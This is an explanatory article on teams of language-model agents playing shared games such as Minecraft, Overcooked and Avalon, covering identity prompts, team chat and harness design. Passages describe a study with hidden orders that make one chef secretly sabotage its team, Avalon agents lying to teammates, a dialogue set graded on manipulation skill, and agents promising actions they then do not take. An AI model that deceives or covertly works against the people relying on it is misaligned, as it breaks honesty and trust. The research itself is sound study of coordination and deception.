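# Teams of language-model agents in shared game worlds: assigned identities, team chat and whether the coordination is genuine

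## What is a team of language-model agents in a shared game world?

A team of language-model agents is a group of AI programs that play one video game together, each controlling its own character, usually with a common goal. Each program runs on a language model, a neural network trained on a very large amount of mostly human-written text to predict how a text continues. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on the same kind of model. In a game, the model receives a written description of what its character can see and is carrying, and writes back what the character should do next.

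Teams range from two agents to several dozen. Researchers typically tell each agent its name, its team and its teammates' names, and many give the team a shared text channel, the team chat. The agents then propose plans, divide up jobs and warn each other of danger, and some teams finish very long tasks. It is still unclear how much of this is coordination, meaning that the agents manage how one agent's best action depends on what another does. The agents may instead work side by side, each much as it would alone, while writing messages that sound like teamwork.

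### One agent, one turn

"Agent" here means a language model that repeatedly reads a description of its situation and chooses an action for one game character. The model only turns text into text. The software around it, called the harness, builds its prompts (the texts it receives before it writes), stores its memory and turns its output into game actions.

*Parallelized Planning-Acting for Multi-Agent LLM Systems in Minecraft* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) includes the full text of one turn by an agent named Steve. Minecraft is a game in which players dig up blocks, craft tools from them and fight monsters in a large three-dimensional landscape. The harness writes the state of the game as a short record: it is day, Steve has full health and is carrying a crafting table, a pig is nearby, and two players called Alex and Notch are close. It refreshes this record every second. It then assembles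 the prompt from standing instructions, the record, the latest chat messages and any action Steve is already carrying out. The chat contains a request from a human player, who has some beef and would like Steve to hunt a pig for porkchops.

The model's answer has three fields: a ready-made routine with its settings, whether the harness should break off the current action, and a reason. Here the routine is to obtain ten porkchops, although the player had mentioned no number, and the reason is the player's request and the pigs. The harness runs the routine through Mineflayer, an open-source JavaScript library that lets a program read a Minecraft player's surroundings and order basic actions such as walking, digging or crafting. Steve's character then goes after the pig.

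Alex and Notch play in the same world as Steve, so a pig that Steve kills is gone for them too, and their own records reflect that at the next refresh. After each round of planning, the model also writes a short message about what Steve currently sees. The harness adds this message to a log and uses the log to build Alex's and Notch's prompts.

A language model keeps nothing from one call to the next, so the prompt must contain everything the agent is meant to take into account. In *Collab-Overcooked* (2025), a set of cooking tasks for pairs of agents, the prompt includes fixed text that covers the rules of the game, the answer format and the actions open to the agent and its teammate. The harness then fills in the current state of the kitchen, the conversation so far and notes from earlier steps. In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents*, Tessera, Szecsenyi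 and colleagues (2026) include the last eight observations and actions, plus a private scratchpad. If the model's answer still contains no legal action after several retries, their harness makes the character stand idle for that turn.

Harnesses differ widely in how much of the playing they leave to the model. Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026), in *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, gave their agents Mineflayer with no ready-made routines except its pathfinding. For each move, the agent wrote a short program, for instance to walk to certain coordinates and mine all the iron ore within 16 blocks, then read the text that came back: its position, its inventory, what it had found or the error it had hit. White, Nottingham and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborating Action by Action*, offer the model 47 commands. An agent can use one command to give four oak logs to a named player,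 which would otherwise take code to find the player, walk over, pick out the logs and drop them.

In Li and colleagues' system, an order for diamond armour sets off a chain of routines that first fetch the wood, stone and iron for the necessary tools, with no further calls to the model. When they switched the chaining off and tested a lone agent, it never made a stone tool. Some of a team's apparent skill is therefore the work of its programmers and should not be credited to the agents.

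### The game worlds

Minecraft gives teams the most freedom. It has no fixed storyline, but players commonly treat killing a monster called the Ender Dragon as the ultimate challenge. Doing so from scratch takes a long series of steps that build on earlier ones, across three separate worlds called dimensions.

Overcooked is a much smaller game, in which chefs share a kitchen and must chop, cook, plate and deliver dishes against the clock. *VS-Bench* (2025) notes that even human players find these operations hard to coordinate. The standard research version, Overcooked-AI, has two chefs. *Bad Apples in the Kitchen* (Heo, Kim and Suh, 2026) extended it to four and added a team chat. Its episodes last 180 seconds, and the score is the number of soups served. The model only picks the next target, such as a particular pot, and an ordinary program steers the chef there.

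ALEM, built by Tessera and colleagues, is between the two in scale. It extends Craftax, a survival game for AI research played on a grid of tiles. Teams of three agents descend through nine levels, where they gather, craft, trade and fight. Some tasks require two or three agents to act on the same target in the same turn, or one agent to finish within a few turns what another has started.

### What sharing a world adds

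Agents that share a world can get in each other's way. In the kitchen of *Theory of Scene* (2026), another Overcooked variant, neither agent can use a station while the other is working at it. White and colleagues designed building tasks in which agents must avoid undoing each other's progress. In ALEM, an agent has a single all-purpose action that it performs on whatever tile its character is facing. The action revives a fallen teammate on that tile but can wound one who is standing.

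Other dependencies reward good timing or a sensible division of work. In *TeamCraft*, a collection of Minecraft tasks (Long, Li and colleagues, 2024), an agent cannot place a block that would hang in mid-air until somebody has built the block underneath. The smelting tasks provide only one or two furnaces, so if one agent is already collecting beef, the others do better to look for fuel than to collect more beef.

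An agent needs to know what its teammates are doing, but it mostly can't see this because its record covers only its own surroundings. In the decentralised version of TeamCraft, an agent learns at the start what its teammates carry and receives nothing about them afterwards. A chat or a shared memory (a store of notes that every member can read) can supply the missing information if the agents write down the right things and the harness puts them into the right prompts.

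Adding agents speeds up a task less than their number suggests. In experiments by Li and colleagues, one agent took 28.3 minutes on average to make a full set of diamond armour, while a team of three took 13.7, about half the time rather than a third. For a set of iron tools, the team was only slightly faster, at 7.8 minutes against 8.5 for one agent. The researchers attribute the shortfall mainly to steps that have to happen in sequence and to agents crowding the same space.

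ALEM moves in steps and waits until every agent has chosen an action, but an ordinary Minecraft server keeps running while agents decide, so the description an agent relies on may be out of date by the time it acts. In the run that Faldor and colleagues describe, each character had a program running only about 40% of the time. Its agent spent the rest of the time reading results and writing the next program, while the monsters and the other three players carried on.

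### Why games, and how the field got here

Games have goals that a computer can check. A Minecraft server records the dragon's death in its log, and Heo and colleagues can count soups. Designers can also control how much the players depend on each other. In ALEM, a single setting raises the number of agents that a joint task requires and shortens the time for handing work over, without changing the map. Games can be repeated too, which matters because a language model may answer the same prompt differently each time. Heo and colleagues ran 720 episodes. The largest runs remain hard to repeat, though. The dragon run of Faldor and colleagues took more than a day and about $520 of model use, and because it is a single run, it cannot show how often such a team would succeed.

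Before language models, most game-playing agents were trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program starts with no knowledge of the game, tries actions and gradually shifts towards those that earn reward. Others learned from recordings of human play. Both types used keyboard presses, mouse movements or similarly basic moves, and they needed a great deal of training to get as far as mining a diamond in Minecraft. A prompted language model skips this stage because its training text already contains guides, recipes and code for the game. Tessera and colleagues trained reinforcement-learning teams in ALEM for a billion steps, after which the teams earned 17.6% of the available reward for coordinated tasks at the hardest setting. A team running on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro earned 17.5% with the rules in its prompt and no practice.

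The starting point for Minecraft was a single agent, *Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023), which used OpenAI's GPT-4 without further training. GPT-4 received the character's inventory, health, position and surroundings as text and wrote a Mineflayer program to control the character. The harness ran the program and returned any errors for another attempt, up to four times per task. A second GPT-4 prompt judged whether the task was complete, and the harness saved working programs in a library for later use. Within 160 rounds of prompting, Voyager collected 63 different kinds of item, 3.3 times as many as the other language-model methods in the comparison.

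Li and colleagues point out that Voyager paused the game server while the model worked out its answer, so nothing could change in the meantime. With several agents on a server, a pause for one would freeze all the others mid-action. Li and colleagues instead let the game run and split each agent into two parts. One part keeps querying the model for the next action while the other carries out the current one, and the model can interrupt the current action if something urgent comes up. In one of their examples, Steve is fighting the dragon with almost no health left when a human player tells it to stop and recover. The model sets the interruption flag and has the character eat a golden apple.

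Progress since then has been quick. In 2022 MineDojo, a research platform for Minecraft, listed killing the dragon from a bare-handed start as a distant ambition. In October 2026 Faldor and colleagues reported that four agents had done it in 27 hours and 14 minutes, in a random world on the Easy setting, with nobody assigning them roles. The goal does not require a team, since they also cite a community project from the previous month in which a single agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 with 37 purpose-built tools, killed the dragon.

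### The puzzle

The training that lets these agents play without practice also makes their conversation hard to interpret. Their training text includes many examples of people working together, who greet each other, announce what they are about to do, offer cover and ask for help. Given a prompt that describes a team and a common enemy, a language model will produce similar messages whether or not they relate to what its character does next.

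A chat log from one of Li and colleagues' dragon fights shows the difficulty. The team must first destroy ten crystals that keep healing the dragon. Notch proposes this and announces an attack on the nearest crystal. Steve agrees and also announces an attack on the nearest crystal. Brine suggests spreading out, with Notch and Brine taking the nearest crystal and the other three taking the rest. Jeb, one of those three, then announces an attack on the nearest crystal. Steve, Brine and Jeb also warn about the same minor monsters in almost the same words. The four may have stood far enough apart that "nearest" meant a different crystal for each, or they may all have shot at the same one.

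Helpful actions are not much better evidence of coordination than helpful messages. In ALEM, teams running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 traded resources with each other more often than any other language-model team and came second on the game's ordinary tasks. But at the hardest setting they earned only 4.2% of the reward for coordinated tasks, less than half the share earned by teams running on a much smaller Google model.

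Winning doesn't prove that a team's coordination is genuine either. When Li and colleagues had agents fight the dragon, teams of three won none of their 12 fights, teams of five won 5 and teams of ten won 11. Better teamwork in the larger groups could explain this, but so could the extra arrows that ten archers shoot, even if none of them reads the chat.

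## How is an agent told who it is and who its teammates are?

The five agents in that dragon fight, Steve, Notch, Brine, Jeb and Alex, all run on the same language model, Alibaba's Qwen-Plus. Nothing in the model itself distinguishes one agent from another, so the harness has to include the agent's name in its prompt at every call.

Li and colleagues cover this step in a single sentence of an appendix. Each agent receives its name, its team and its teammates' names, "to simulate a human-like multi-agent collaborative scenario". They do not print the prompt. Several other groups print theirs, and the contents vary a good deal.

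A prompt can give an agent a name, a team, a list of teammates, a role and a persona. Each serves a different purpose, and a prompt can include any of them without the others.

### What each piece of information does

Agents use names mainly to direct actions and messages to each other. In MINDcraft, the Minecraft platform that White and colleagues use, an agent called Jill_0 gives Andy_0 a cooked rabbit with a command that includes Andy_0's name. Jill_0 also needs the name to walk over to Andy_0 or start a conversation. In a chat that everyone reads, names also show who should answer. Heo and colleagues instruct each chef to respond only to instructions explicitly addressed to it, and their harness prompts the model for a reply when a message addresses its chef directly.

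Names also let agents keep records about one another. *Agents in Games* (2026), a report by the American start-up investor Y Combinator, describes a three-hour run in which 50 agents in a Minecraft world were told to build a thriving civilization. When food ran short, an agent named Ines kept a file of colonists in need, listing each one's name, health and location.

A team affiliation is a label for a side, used mainly to route messages. In Li and colleagues' system, the function that sends a chat message takes a team name as a parameter, and in the log, Notch sends its plan for the crystals to team "A". The label makes no practical difference when the world has only one team, but Li and colleagues also stage battles between two teams, where a plan sent to the wrong side would warn the enemy.

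An agent uses the list of teammates to tell friends from enemies. The record of Steve's surroundings gives the names of nearby players but not their sides. The routine for attacking another player takes a player's name, and its published description mentions no check on which side that player is on. So in a battle, an agent that has only its own name and team label can't tell whom to shoot. A purely cooperative game has no enemies, so the agent uses the list only to learn how many others there are and whom it can ask for help.

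A role is an agent's share of the work, and the game's code determines how much it limits what the agent can do. In ALEM, the survival game built by Tessera and colleagues, the rules give each role different abilities. A miner always succeeds at crafting a pickaxe, while a teammate with another role succeeds 70% of the time on the easy setting and 10% on the hard one. Foragers can store three times as much food and drink, and warriors do double damage at close range. In Heo and colleagues' kitchen, a role is only an instruction. Any chef can chop, cook or serve, and the code doesn't stop a chef from ignoring its role.

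A persona is an invented character, with traits such as age, occupation, personality and values. It mostly affects how an agent writes, whereas a role affects what the agent is supposed to do. The Minecraft and Overcooked teams discussed here mostly have no personas. Saad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) offer a partial example in *AVCORP*, a collection of dialogues that language models wrote for a game of deception. Each character has a fixed level of skill, in reasoning for the honest players and in manipulation for the dishonest ones. A skilled manipulator makes a flat lie subtle and believable, while a clumsy one makes the same lie easy to refute. Heo and colleagues use the word "persona" differently, for hidden orders that make one chef work against its team. Those orders change what the chef does as well as how it writes, so they are closer to a secret role.

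### How the printed prompts word it

White and colleagues begin their prompt by telling the agent that it is "a task-focused Minecraft bot named Jill_0". They name its teammate later, in the task description, which requires Jill_0 to make a cooked rabbit and a mushroom stew with "other agents/bots, namely Andy_0" and to divide the work with it. Neither bot is assigned a role. In a version for four agents, however, one duty depends on a bot's name, because all the finished food must go to the bot whose name starts with "Andy".

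The first sentence of ALEM's prompt gives the agent its number, role and team size: "You are Agent 1 (forager) in a 3-agent cooperative survival game." The harness lists the teammates separately, in the description of the world it writes every turn. A sample entry lists Agent 0 as a warrior, one step to the west, with a health of 9. This is much more detail than Steve's record provides, which is only names.

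Agents sometimes use this information when they plan. In one private note Tessera and colleagues reproduce, a warrior running on Gemini 3.1 Pro intends to give wood to Agent 1, walk to the crafting table and make a pickaxe. The agent adds that the pickaxe may fail because it is a warrior, and that it will keep trying if so.

Heo and colleagues' prompt is the most directive. It describes the agent as one of several "cooperative AI chefs" on a team that always consists of exactly Player1 to Player4, and the map marks the agent's own character with "(You)". Each player then gets a cycle of work:

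- Player1 fetches onions.
- Player2 fetches tomatoes.
- Player3 slices the ingredients and carries them to the pots.
- Player4 cooks and serves.

A chef may take over another's work only when that role has been idle for many actions and the whole line is stuck. One call to the model chooses a chef's next target and a separate call writes its chat messages, so both calls must include the chef's identity. Under the chat prompt, the model must look up its own role in the log before replying to a teammate and keep its reply consistent with that role.

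Faldor and colleagues tell their agents far less. They list the other team members in a brief note and leave the players to decide how to share the work. All four players, named janesick, auratian, gyldenia and bulicame, are instances of the same coding agent with the same general instructions, so at first little but their names sets them apart. Y Combinator gave its 50 agents a directory of one another, direct messages and a shared workspace. Even a plain list may have side effects, since Ada, the first entry in the directory, became the colony's de facto leader.

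| System | Names | How agents learn who is on the team | Role in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Steve, Notch, Jeb | team label and teammates' names | none described |
| White and colleagues | Jill_0, Andy_0 | names inside the task description | none |
| Tessera and colleagues | Agent 0 to Agent 2 | list with role, position and health, every turn | forager, miner or warrior |
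| Heo and colleagues | Player1 to Player4 | fixed list of four | one work cycle each |
| Faldor and colleagues | janesick, auratian and others | brief note | none |
| Y Combinator | Ada, Ines and others | directory of 50 agents | none described |

Several of these prompts also include rules to stop an agent from taking on another agent's identity. A language model continues text, and a likely continuation of a conversation among teammates is the next teammate's line. White and colleagues' harness marks each message from another agent with the tag "(FROM OTHER BOT)", and their prompt tells Jill_0 to respond only as Jill_0 and never to write that tag. Heo and colleagues forbid chefs to address themselves by name or reply to their own messages. In Li and colleagues' log, one message starts with "Brine: Brine:", probably because the model wrote the speaker's name and the harness then added it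 again.

### Talking to an agent as if it were a person

A human-style prompt addresses the agent like a human player or teammate. Li and colleagues give two examples, both chat messages from a human player to Steve. One is the request for porkchops, which begins "Hey Steve", and the other is the warning during the dragon fight that Steve is "in grave danger".

Neither message names a routine or its settings, so the model has to work out which routine would satisfy the player. The warning, for instance, did not mention a golden apple.

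The porkchop example is better evidence that the agent responds to people. Steve's health and hunger bars were full and nothing in its record gave it a reason to go after the pig, so the request very likely caused the hunt. In the other example, the record already showed a health of 1.2 out of 20 and four golden apples in the inventory. The model's stated reason included both the low health and the player's advice. The agent might well have eaten the apple without being told, and Li and colleagues do not report a rerun without the warning.

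A standing prompt can be human-style too. White and colleagues call their agent a bot, then a few lines later tell it to behave like "a typical Minecraft player, rather than an AI". They also tell it to keep replies short, not to apologize constantly and, at the end of the prompt, to take a deep breath and have fun. Most of this governs tone, but one instruction addresses a familiar weakness of these teams, in which agents promise to do something and then don't do it. The agent must not answer a request with "On my way! Give me a moment." It should write "On my way!" and put the command for walking there in the same reply.

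This prompt's wording affects how to interpret the transcripts, because an agent that thanks a teammate or offers help is at least partly following instructions to be human-like and to collaborate. Whether names, roles or personas change how a team plays is a separate question, and answering it requires experiments that change only those parts of the prompt.

### A specimen prompt, line by line

The prompt below is an invented example for a Minecraft match between two teams. It contains all five kinds of identity information and ends with a human-style message.

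```
Your name is Wren. You play for team Blue.
Your teammates are Otto and Pia. All other players are on team Red.
Your job is to mine iron and store it in the chest at the base.
You are a retired quarryman and speak in short, dry sentences.
To write to your team, use say("Blue", message).
To hand something over, use give(player, item, count).
Players near you: Otto, Rex.
Message from Otto: "Wren, can you get me six iron? I'll make the buckets."
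```

*Your name is Wren. You play for team Blue.* The name lets the model recognize that the request at the bottom is addressed to it. Without the name, the model would have to guess whether to fetch the iron that Otto wants from Wren. The agent uses the team label as the first setting of the `say` command. If the harness filled in that setting automatically, the agent could chat with its team without seeing the label.

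The agent is told, *Your teammates are Otto and Pia. All other players are on team Red.* The harness reports that Otto and Rex are nearby but not which team each is on. The agent can tell from the first sentence that Otto is a teammate and from the second that Rex is an enemy. Without the second sentence, Rex could be a bystander.

The agent's role is given in the line *Your job is to mine iron and store it in the chest at the base.* Otto's request roughly fits this role, although the iron would go to Otto instead of the chest. If Otto had asked for bread, the prompt would not make clear whether the job or the teammate comes first. Heo and colleagues' chat prompt covers this case by instructing each chef to accept requests that fit its role and either redirect others to the chef responsible or briefly push back.

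Wren's prompt might include a persona such as *You are a retired quarryman and speak in short, dry sentences.* Wren might then write "Six iron. Fine." instead of "Sure, I'll bring it right over!" The persona doesn't obviously affect where Wren digs, though a model may still infer from it, for instance, that a quarryman would rather cut stone.

*To write to your team* and *To hand something over* explain how to use commands, and the only identity information in them is the word "Blue". The agent uses the information from the other lines when it runs these commands. For example, it has to copy Otto's name into `give` for the iron to reach the right player.

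*Players near you* comes from the game and changes from turn to turn, while everything above it can stay the same for the whole match.

The wording *Message from Otto* doesn't show whether Otto is a person or another agent. If the difference matters, the harness has to label the sender, as MINDcraft does.

The model can ignore any of these lines. It could give the iron to Rex unless a rule in the harness or the game prevented it.

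### When the sides are secret

All these cooperative prompts give the agent a true list of its teammates, or at least a way to look them up. In the game Avalon, some players don't get this list. The players belong to a good majority or an evil minority, and they play only through talk, votes and secret choices. In each round, a leader picks some of them for a quest. Evil players on the quest can make it fail, and the good side wins if three of five quests succeed.

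In *Cooperation on the Fly*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2023) had seven agents play Avalon, four good and three evil. Every agent's prompt contained the rules, its own role and its objective. Evil agents also got a note naming their teammates. Merlin, a good player, got one naming the evil players, and Percival, also good, got one naming two players, one of them Merlin and the other an evil impostor. The other two good players, the Loyal Servants, got no note. They each had a name, a side and a role, but had to work out who their teammates were from what happened in the game.

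*Bayesian Social Deduction with Graph-Informed Language Models* (2025) describes this as reasoning under constraints. The number of evil players is fixed, and a failed quest must have included at least one of them. Suppose there are five players, two of them evil, and Alice is good but has no other information. The other four players form six possible evil pairs. If Bob and Charlie go on a quest and it fails, that rules out only the pair of Diana and Eve. If Alice then goes on a quest with Bob and that fails too, Bob must be evil, because Alice did not sabotage it. Three pairs remain, each including Bob.

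A successful quest usually reveals less than a failed one, because an evil player may let it succeed to gain trust. Shi and colleagues made evil agents sabotage every quest they joined. In the first three rounds, one saboteur was enough to make a quest fail, so a success cleared everyone who had taken part. In the last two rounds it took two, so a successful team could still include one evil player.

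Even so, agents running on GPT-4 found the task hard. When a good agent was leader, it picked a team that could succeed 64% of the time. A Loyal Servant who chose itself and filled the other places at random would do so about 38% of the time, averaged over the five rounds. Some of that gap comes from Merlin, who takes a turn as leader and knows which players are evil without having to deduce it. Chat didn't help much. Without discussion, good leaders picked a team that could succeed 69% of the time, and the good side won 47% of games, compared with 64% and 50% with discussion. In one discussion, an agent said that player 6 had not been on a quest recently, although player 6 had been on the previous one.

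Accuracy improved most, to 83%, when Shi and colleagues gave the leader a summary of the established facts and had it write and run a short Python program to find the players most likely to be good, instead of reasoning in ordinary prose. The 2025 paper likewise uses a separate probability model for the deduction. Shi and colleagues ran only 30 games per condition, and GPT-4 is now an old model, so their figures are mainly of historical interest.

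*Trust, Lies, and Long Memories* (Ellawela, 2026) used OpenAI's more recent GPT-5.1 and kept the players' names fixed over many games. In the printed prompts, an evil agent gets a list of names after "Your evil teammates are:", while an ordinary good agent is told to deduce who the evil players are. After each game, the agents learned everyone's role and wrote notes about each other, which the harness added to their later prompts.

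Over a series of 50 games, the names gained reputations through these notes. The two players with the largest number of favourable descriptions after game 20 joined 46% more of the approved quest teams in the remaining games than the two with the fewest. All five players ran on the same model, and the harness drew new roles at random each game, so a name's good record was no evidence of its current side. In game 35 an agent pointed this out, warning that relying on past games "can be a trap". The comparison is a correlation based on four players in one series, but it suggests that a name can affect how teammates treat an agent even when it carries no information about the agent's side.

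A small model can be trained to infer which side each player is on. Saad and colleagues built 250 five-player games with scripted votes and quest results and dialogue written by language models, and trained Qwen3-8B to identify the two evil players from the dialogue, votes and results. On 25 held-out games, the best trained version beat GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and matched Claude Opus 5.5. Those games came from the same process as the training games, which favours the trained model. In a more independent test on 20 games played by humans, every trained version did better than the untrained Qwen3-8B in all rounds, on a score that penalises both missed evil players and false accusations.

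## How does the shared chat work?

A game of Avalon pauses while its players talk, but Minecraft keeps running, so the dragon keeps healing while an agent composes a message. The harness therefore has to specify when each agent reads the chat, when it can write, and what its character does in the meantime. Li and colleagues describe their solution in unusual detail, and it helps explain the odd repetitions in their dragon-fight log.

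### Planning and acting at the same time

Of the two parts into which they split each agent, the one that queries the model is called the planning thread and the one that carries out actions the acting thread. Each planning call has the same form:

```
new action, interrupt flag = LLM(S, O, C, A)
```

S is the system prompt, the instructions that stay the same throughout. O is the agent's current observation, C is the most recent chat, and A is its character's current action. The model returns a proposed next action and a yes-or-no flag for whether to interrupt the current one.

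The planning thread puts each proposal into a buffer that holds only one action, so a new proposal overwrites any that is still waiting. The acting thread normally finishes its routine before taking the action in the buffer. If the model has set the flag, the acting thread drops its routine and switches to the new action immediately.

Li and colleagues illustrate this with a timeline. While an agent carries out action 1, the model produces plans 2, 3 and 4, none of them urgent. Plans 2 and 3 never reach the game, because plan 4 has replaced them by the time action 1 ends. Plan 6 is flagged as urgent, so it stops action 4 halfway. To continue its current action, an agent proposes it again. In the dragon fight, Notch orders the same attack on the crystals a second time, explaining that its health is full and nothing else needs attention.

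Overlapping the two threads saves some time. Suppose that planning takes 4 seconds, an action takes 30, and the agent needs three actions with no interruptions. The total depends on whether it takes turns between planning and acting or does both at once:

```
taking turns:  (4 + 30) + (4 + 30) + (4 + 30)      = 102 seconds
overlapping:   4 + max(4, 30) + max(4, 30) + 30    =  94 seconds
```

In the second line, each "max" is the longer of the current action and the planning of the next one, which happen at the same time. Only the first plan adds to the total time, because no action is running while the model makes it. The saving is therefore 8 seconds. An approximate formula in the paper gives 12 because it counts all the planning time as saved.

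With very short actions, the character has to wait for the model instead. If each action took 2 seconds, the total time would be 18 seconds with taking turns and 14 with overlapping. With overlapping, the character would still stand idle for 2 seconds before each of the second and third actions. The ready-made routines help avoid this, since a single order for diamond armour can keep a character busy for minutes.

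Saving 8 seconds in 102 is modest, and Li and colleagues call it a secondary benefit. They care more about how fast an agent can react. Suppose a teammate asks for help one second into an agent's 30-second action. An agent that alternates between acting and planning would finish the action, plan for 4 seconds, and respond 33 seconds after the request. With overlapping threads, the next round of planning starts at most 4 seconds after the request and takes another 4, so the agent can respond within 8 seconds.

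This design requires many model calls. At 4 seconds per call, the model produces about seven plans during a 30-second action, and the acting thread uses only the last one unless the model interrupts the action. Li and colleagues list the number of calls as a limitation of their system, along with the model's tendency to interrupt actions for no good reason.

### What one agent learns from another

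The harness stores a central memory for the whole team in ordinary files. This memory contains the chat log, a history of each agent's actions and each agent's latest observation, which overwrites the previous one.

An agent's prompt uses little of this. In the published algorithm, the planning thread looks up the agent's own observation, its own current action and the chat. The central memory contains Alex's health, for example, but the model call for Steve doesn't include it unless somebody has mentioned it in the chat. So although the memory is shared, agents learn nearly everything about their teammates' situation through the chat.

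Agents add to the chat in two ways. In *passive communication*, an agent automatically sends a short message after every round of planning. In *active communication*, the model chooses to send a message as its next action, instead of digging or fighting. The action history shows that Notch's opening proposal to destroy the crystals was active. Notch chose the chat routine first, because it said the team should know the plan before the attack, and then chose to attack.

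An active message goes through the same one-slot buffer as any other action. If the model proposes a warning to the team while Steve is fighting, the warning waits until the fight ends, unless the model also sets the interrupt flag to make Steve stop fighting. A later proposal can overwrite the warning before Steve sends it, so the team never sees it. Passive messages bypass the buffer because the planning thread sends them while the character continues its current action.

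Active messages are more informative than passive ones about whether a team coordinates. Notch gave up a turn of acting to announce its plan, whereas a passive message appears whether or not the agent has anything useful to say. A busy chat may therefore only mean that the planning threads are running. The chat log doesn't mark which messages are which, so a reader has to check it against the action history.

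### How much of the chat an agent reads

The harness stores the whole chat log but gives each agent only the latest messages. The number of messages equals the number of agents on the team, so a member of a five-agent team gets the last five.

If five agents each post a passive message after every 4-second plan, the last five messages cover only about 4 seconds. A division of work the team agreed on a minute earlier would no longer appear in any agent's prompt unless agents kept restating it, so some of the repetition in the log may be useful, whatever its cause.

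A longer window also costs more, because companies that sell access to language models charge by the token, a unit of text about as long as a short word. Li and colleagues found that the number of input tokens per call rose linearly with the length of the window. Output length hardly changed, because the answer format limits it, and response times levelled off as the window grew.

As a team grows, the total chat its agents read rises faster than the amount each agent reads, because there are more agents and each reads more. With messages of 50 tokens, each member of a five-agent team reads 250 tokens of chat per call, or 1,250 across the team. In a ten-agent team, each reads 500, or 5,000 across the team. Doubling the team quadruples the chat that the models process, but the total prompt text grows less than that because each prompt also includes standing instructions, which stay the same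 length.

### Messages from the harness

During boss fights, the harness also posts to the chat under the label "SystemInfo", giving the monster's remaining health and the number of crystals still standing. The dragon-fight log opens with three of these messages, one listing ten crystals and two giving the dragon's health as 200.

These lines can coordinate a team without any help from its members. If the crystal count drops to zero, all five agents can turn on the dragon at once because they have all read the same number, which would look to an observer like a well-timed joint attack. Before the fight, the harness also uses a single model call to divide the equipment among the agents, then moves them to the battlefield.

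The updates may crowd out the agents' own messages. Four of the first seven log entries come from the harness. If these count towards the window, Brine's prompt for the seventh entry contained one message from Notch, one from Steve and three identical reports of the dragon's health. The line with the number of crystals would already have dropped out of the window.

ALEM has a similar feature, but puts it in each agent's observation. Tessera and colleagues add a note there when a nearby task needs several agents, for example that a construction site requires two agents to build at the same time. They tested how much such help matters with a team running on Google's Gemma-4-31B. Given a chat and the rules of the ordinary game, but no rules or notes about joint tasks, the team earned 0.7% of the available reward for coordinated tasks at the hardest setting. With those rules and notes, it earned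 8.8%. The agents could talk in both cases, so the chat alone did not let them work out what joint tasks required.

### Reading the dragon-fight log again

Four of the five agents in that log claim the nearest crystal, and Notch, Steve and Brine also explain the plan in nearly the same words.

One likely reason is that the agents share a model and have very similar prompts. Five copies of Qwen-Plus given the same rules and shown the same dragon will tend to make the same plan, even without a chat.

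An agent may also post a message without having seen what its teammates wrote in the meantime, because a model call works only from the prompt it received at the start. In *Time to Talk*, Eckhaus, Berger and Stanovsky (2025) describe this in an agent they built to play Mafia, a hidden-role game much like Avalon, in a group chat with people. Messages that arrive while the agent is deciding and writing change neither its decision nor its text. The researchers compare this to people who start typing a reply just as somebody else posts one.

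Their agent's messages are especially likely to cross with other players' messages because the harness delays each one by one second per word, to imitate human typing. The agent's messages averaged nearly 11 words, so the conversation could move on for about 11 seconds before a typical message appeared. The agent repeated itself about once per game, roughly twice as often as the human players, though the numbers varied widely between games.

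Li and colleagues label the dragon-fight messages only "Day 1 - Morning", so the labels don't show which messages agents sent before seeing each other's. Steve's remark that it is ready with its bow fits Notch's request for everyone to be ready to assist. Brine pairs itself with Notch on the nearest crystal, the target Notch had announced, so Brine's prompt very probably included Notch's message. But Brine then asks Steve to spread out with Alex and Jeb, although Steve had just claimed the nearest crystal too. Either Brine's model call began before Steve's message arrived, or the model overruled or ignored the message.

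Even a team that agreed with Brine would have had trouble carrying out the proposal. The attack routine takes the type of target, the weapon and whether to continue with the next target of that type. Notch's order specifies "end_crystal" and a bow, and the routine's published description includes no setting for picking one crystal among ten. An agent can promise in the chat to attack the crystal on the far side, but it can't specify that crystal in the attack command. The program selects the crystal, perhaps based on where the character is standing.

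The agents may still have been far enough apart for "nearest" to mean different crystals. A sample observation from a dragon fight, evidently Alex's, is slight evidence against this because it lists Steve, Brine, Jeb and Notch as nearby players. However, Alex had already lost health by then, so the observation doesn't show where everyone stood at the start, and "nearby" could cover a wide area.

*LLMs are General Asynchronous Agents* (2026) proposes a way to reduce crossing. Its framework runs several instances of one language model at the same time and lets them see each other's unfinished text. One instance can take in a new message while another is still reasoning, and the second can adjust before it finishes. The model needs no further training. In a team chat, Steve's model could then receive Notch's claim to the nearest crystal while still working on its own announcement.

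### Other ways to build a channel

Other harnesses differ in when an agent can send a message, who receives it and what the agents can write down elsewhere.

| System | When an agent can send a message | Who receives it | Notes outside the chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | after every plan, or as a chosen action | the team | central memory |
| Tessera and colleagues | once per turn, if it wants to | both teammates | private scratchpad |
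| Heo and colleagues | when a program detects a problem or a teammate addresses it | all four chefs | none described |
| Faldor and colleagues | at any time | all four players | private and shared memory |
| Y Combinator | at any time | the agent it writes to | shared files |

ALEM's chat is the simplest to follow because the game runs in turns. Along with its action, each agent may send the whole team one message of up to 400 characters. All three agents choose at the same time, so teammates can't act on a message until the next turn. The prompt therefore suggests wording such as "Dig on tree next turn", which gives the others time to get ready. The harness keeps messages from the last eight turns in view, compared with about one round for Steve.

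Agents in ALEM can send a message and act in the same turn. They can also make a formal request for a resource such as wood, but this uses their action. The request stays up for ten turns, during which a teammate can hand over the wood from any distance. A teammate can give only in response to a request. A gift in ALEM, unlike a friendly message, therefore shows that two agents' choices fitted together.

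Each ALEM agent can also write up to 1,000 characters of private notes per turn. The two models that Tessera and colleagues examined used far less than that. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 207 characters of notes and 132 of chat, and Gemma-4-31B averaged 153 and 104. Gemini used the notes mainly to plan ahead. In its note about giving wood to Agent 1, for instance, the warrior planned the gift for turn 11 because it expected Agent 1 to ask on turn 10. Gemma mostly recorded positions and other facts about the current state. Neither model wrote many notes about what had already happened or failed.

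In Heo and colleagues' kitchen, a program checks for signs of trouble, such as a stuck chef, a pot that makes no progress or a target that keeps recurring. It then calls one chef's chat model and instructs it to say something, without telling it what triggered the call. The model has to work out the problem from the state of the kitchen, the recent actions and the chat. A chef that is only replying to a teammate may stay silent. A waiting period between messages stops the chefs from talking endlessly.

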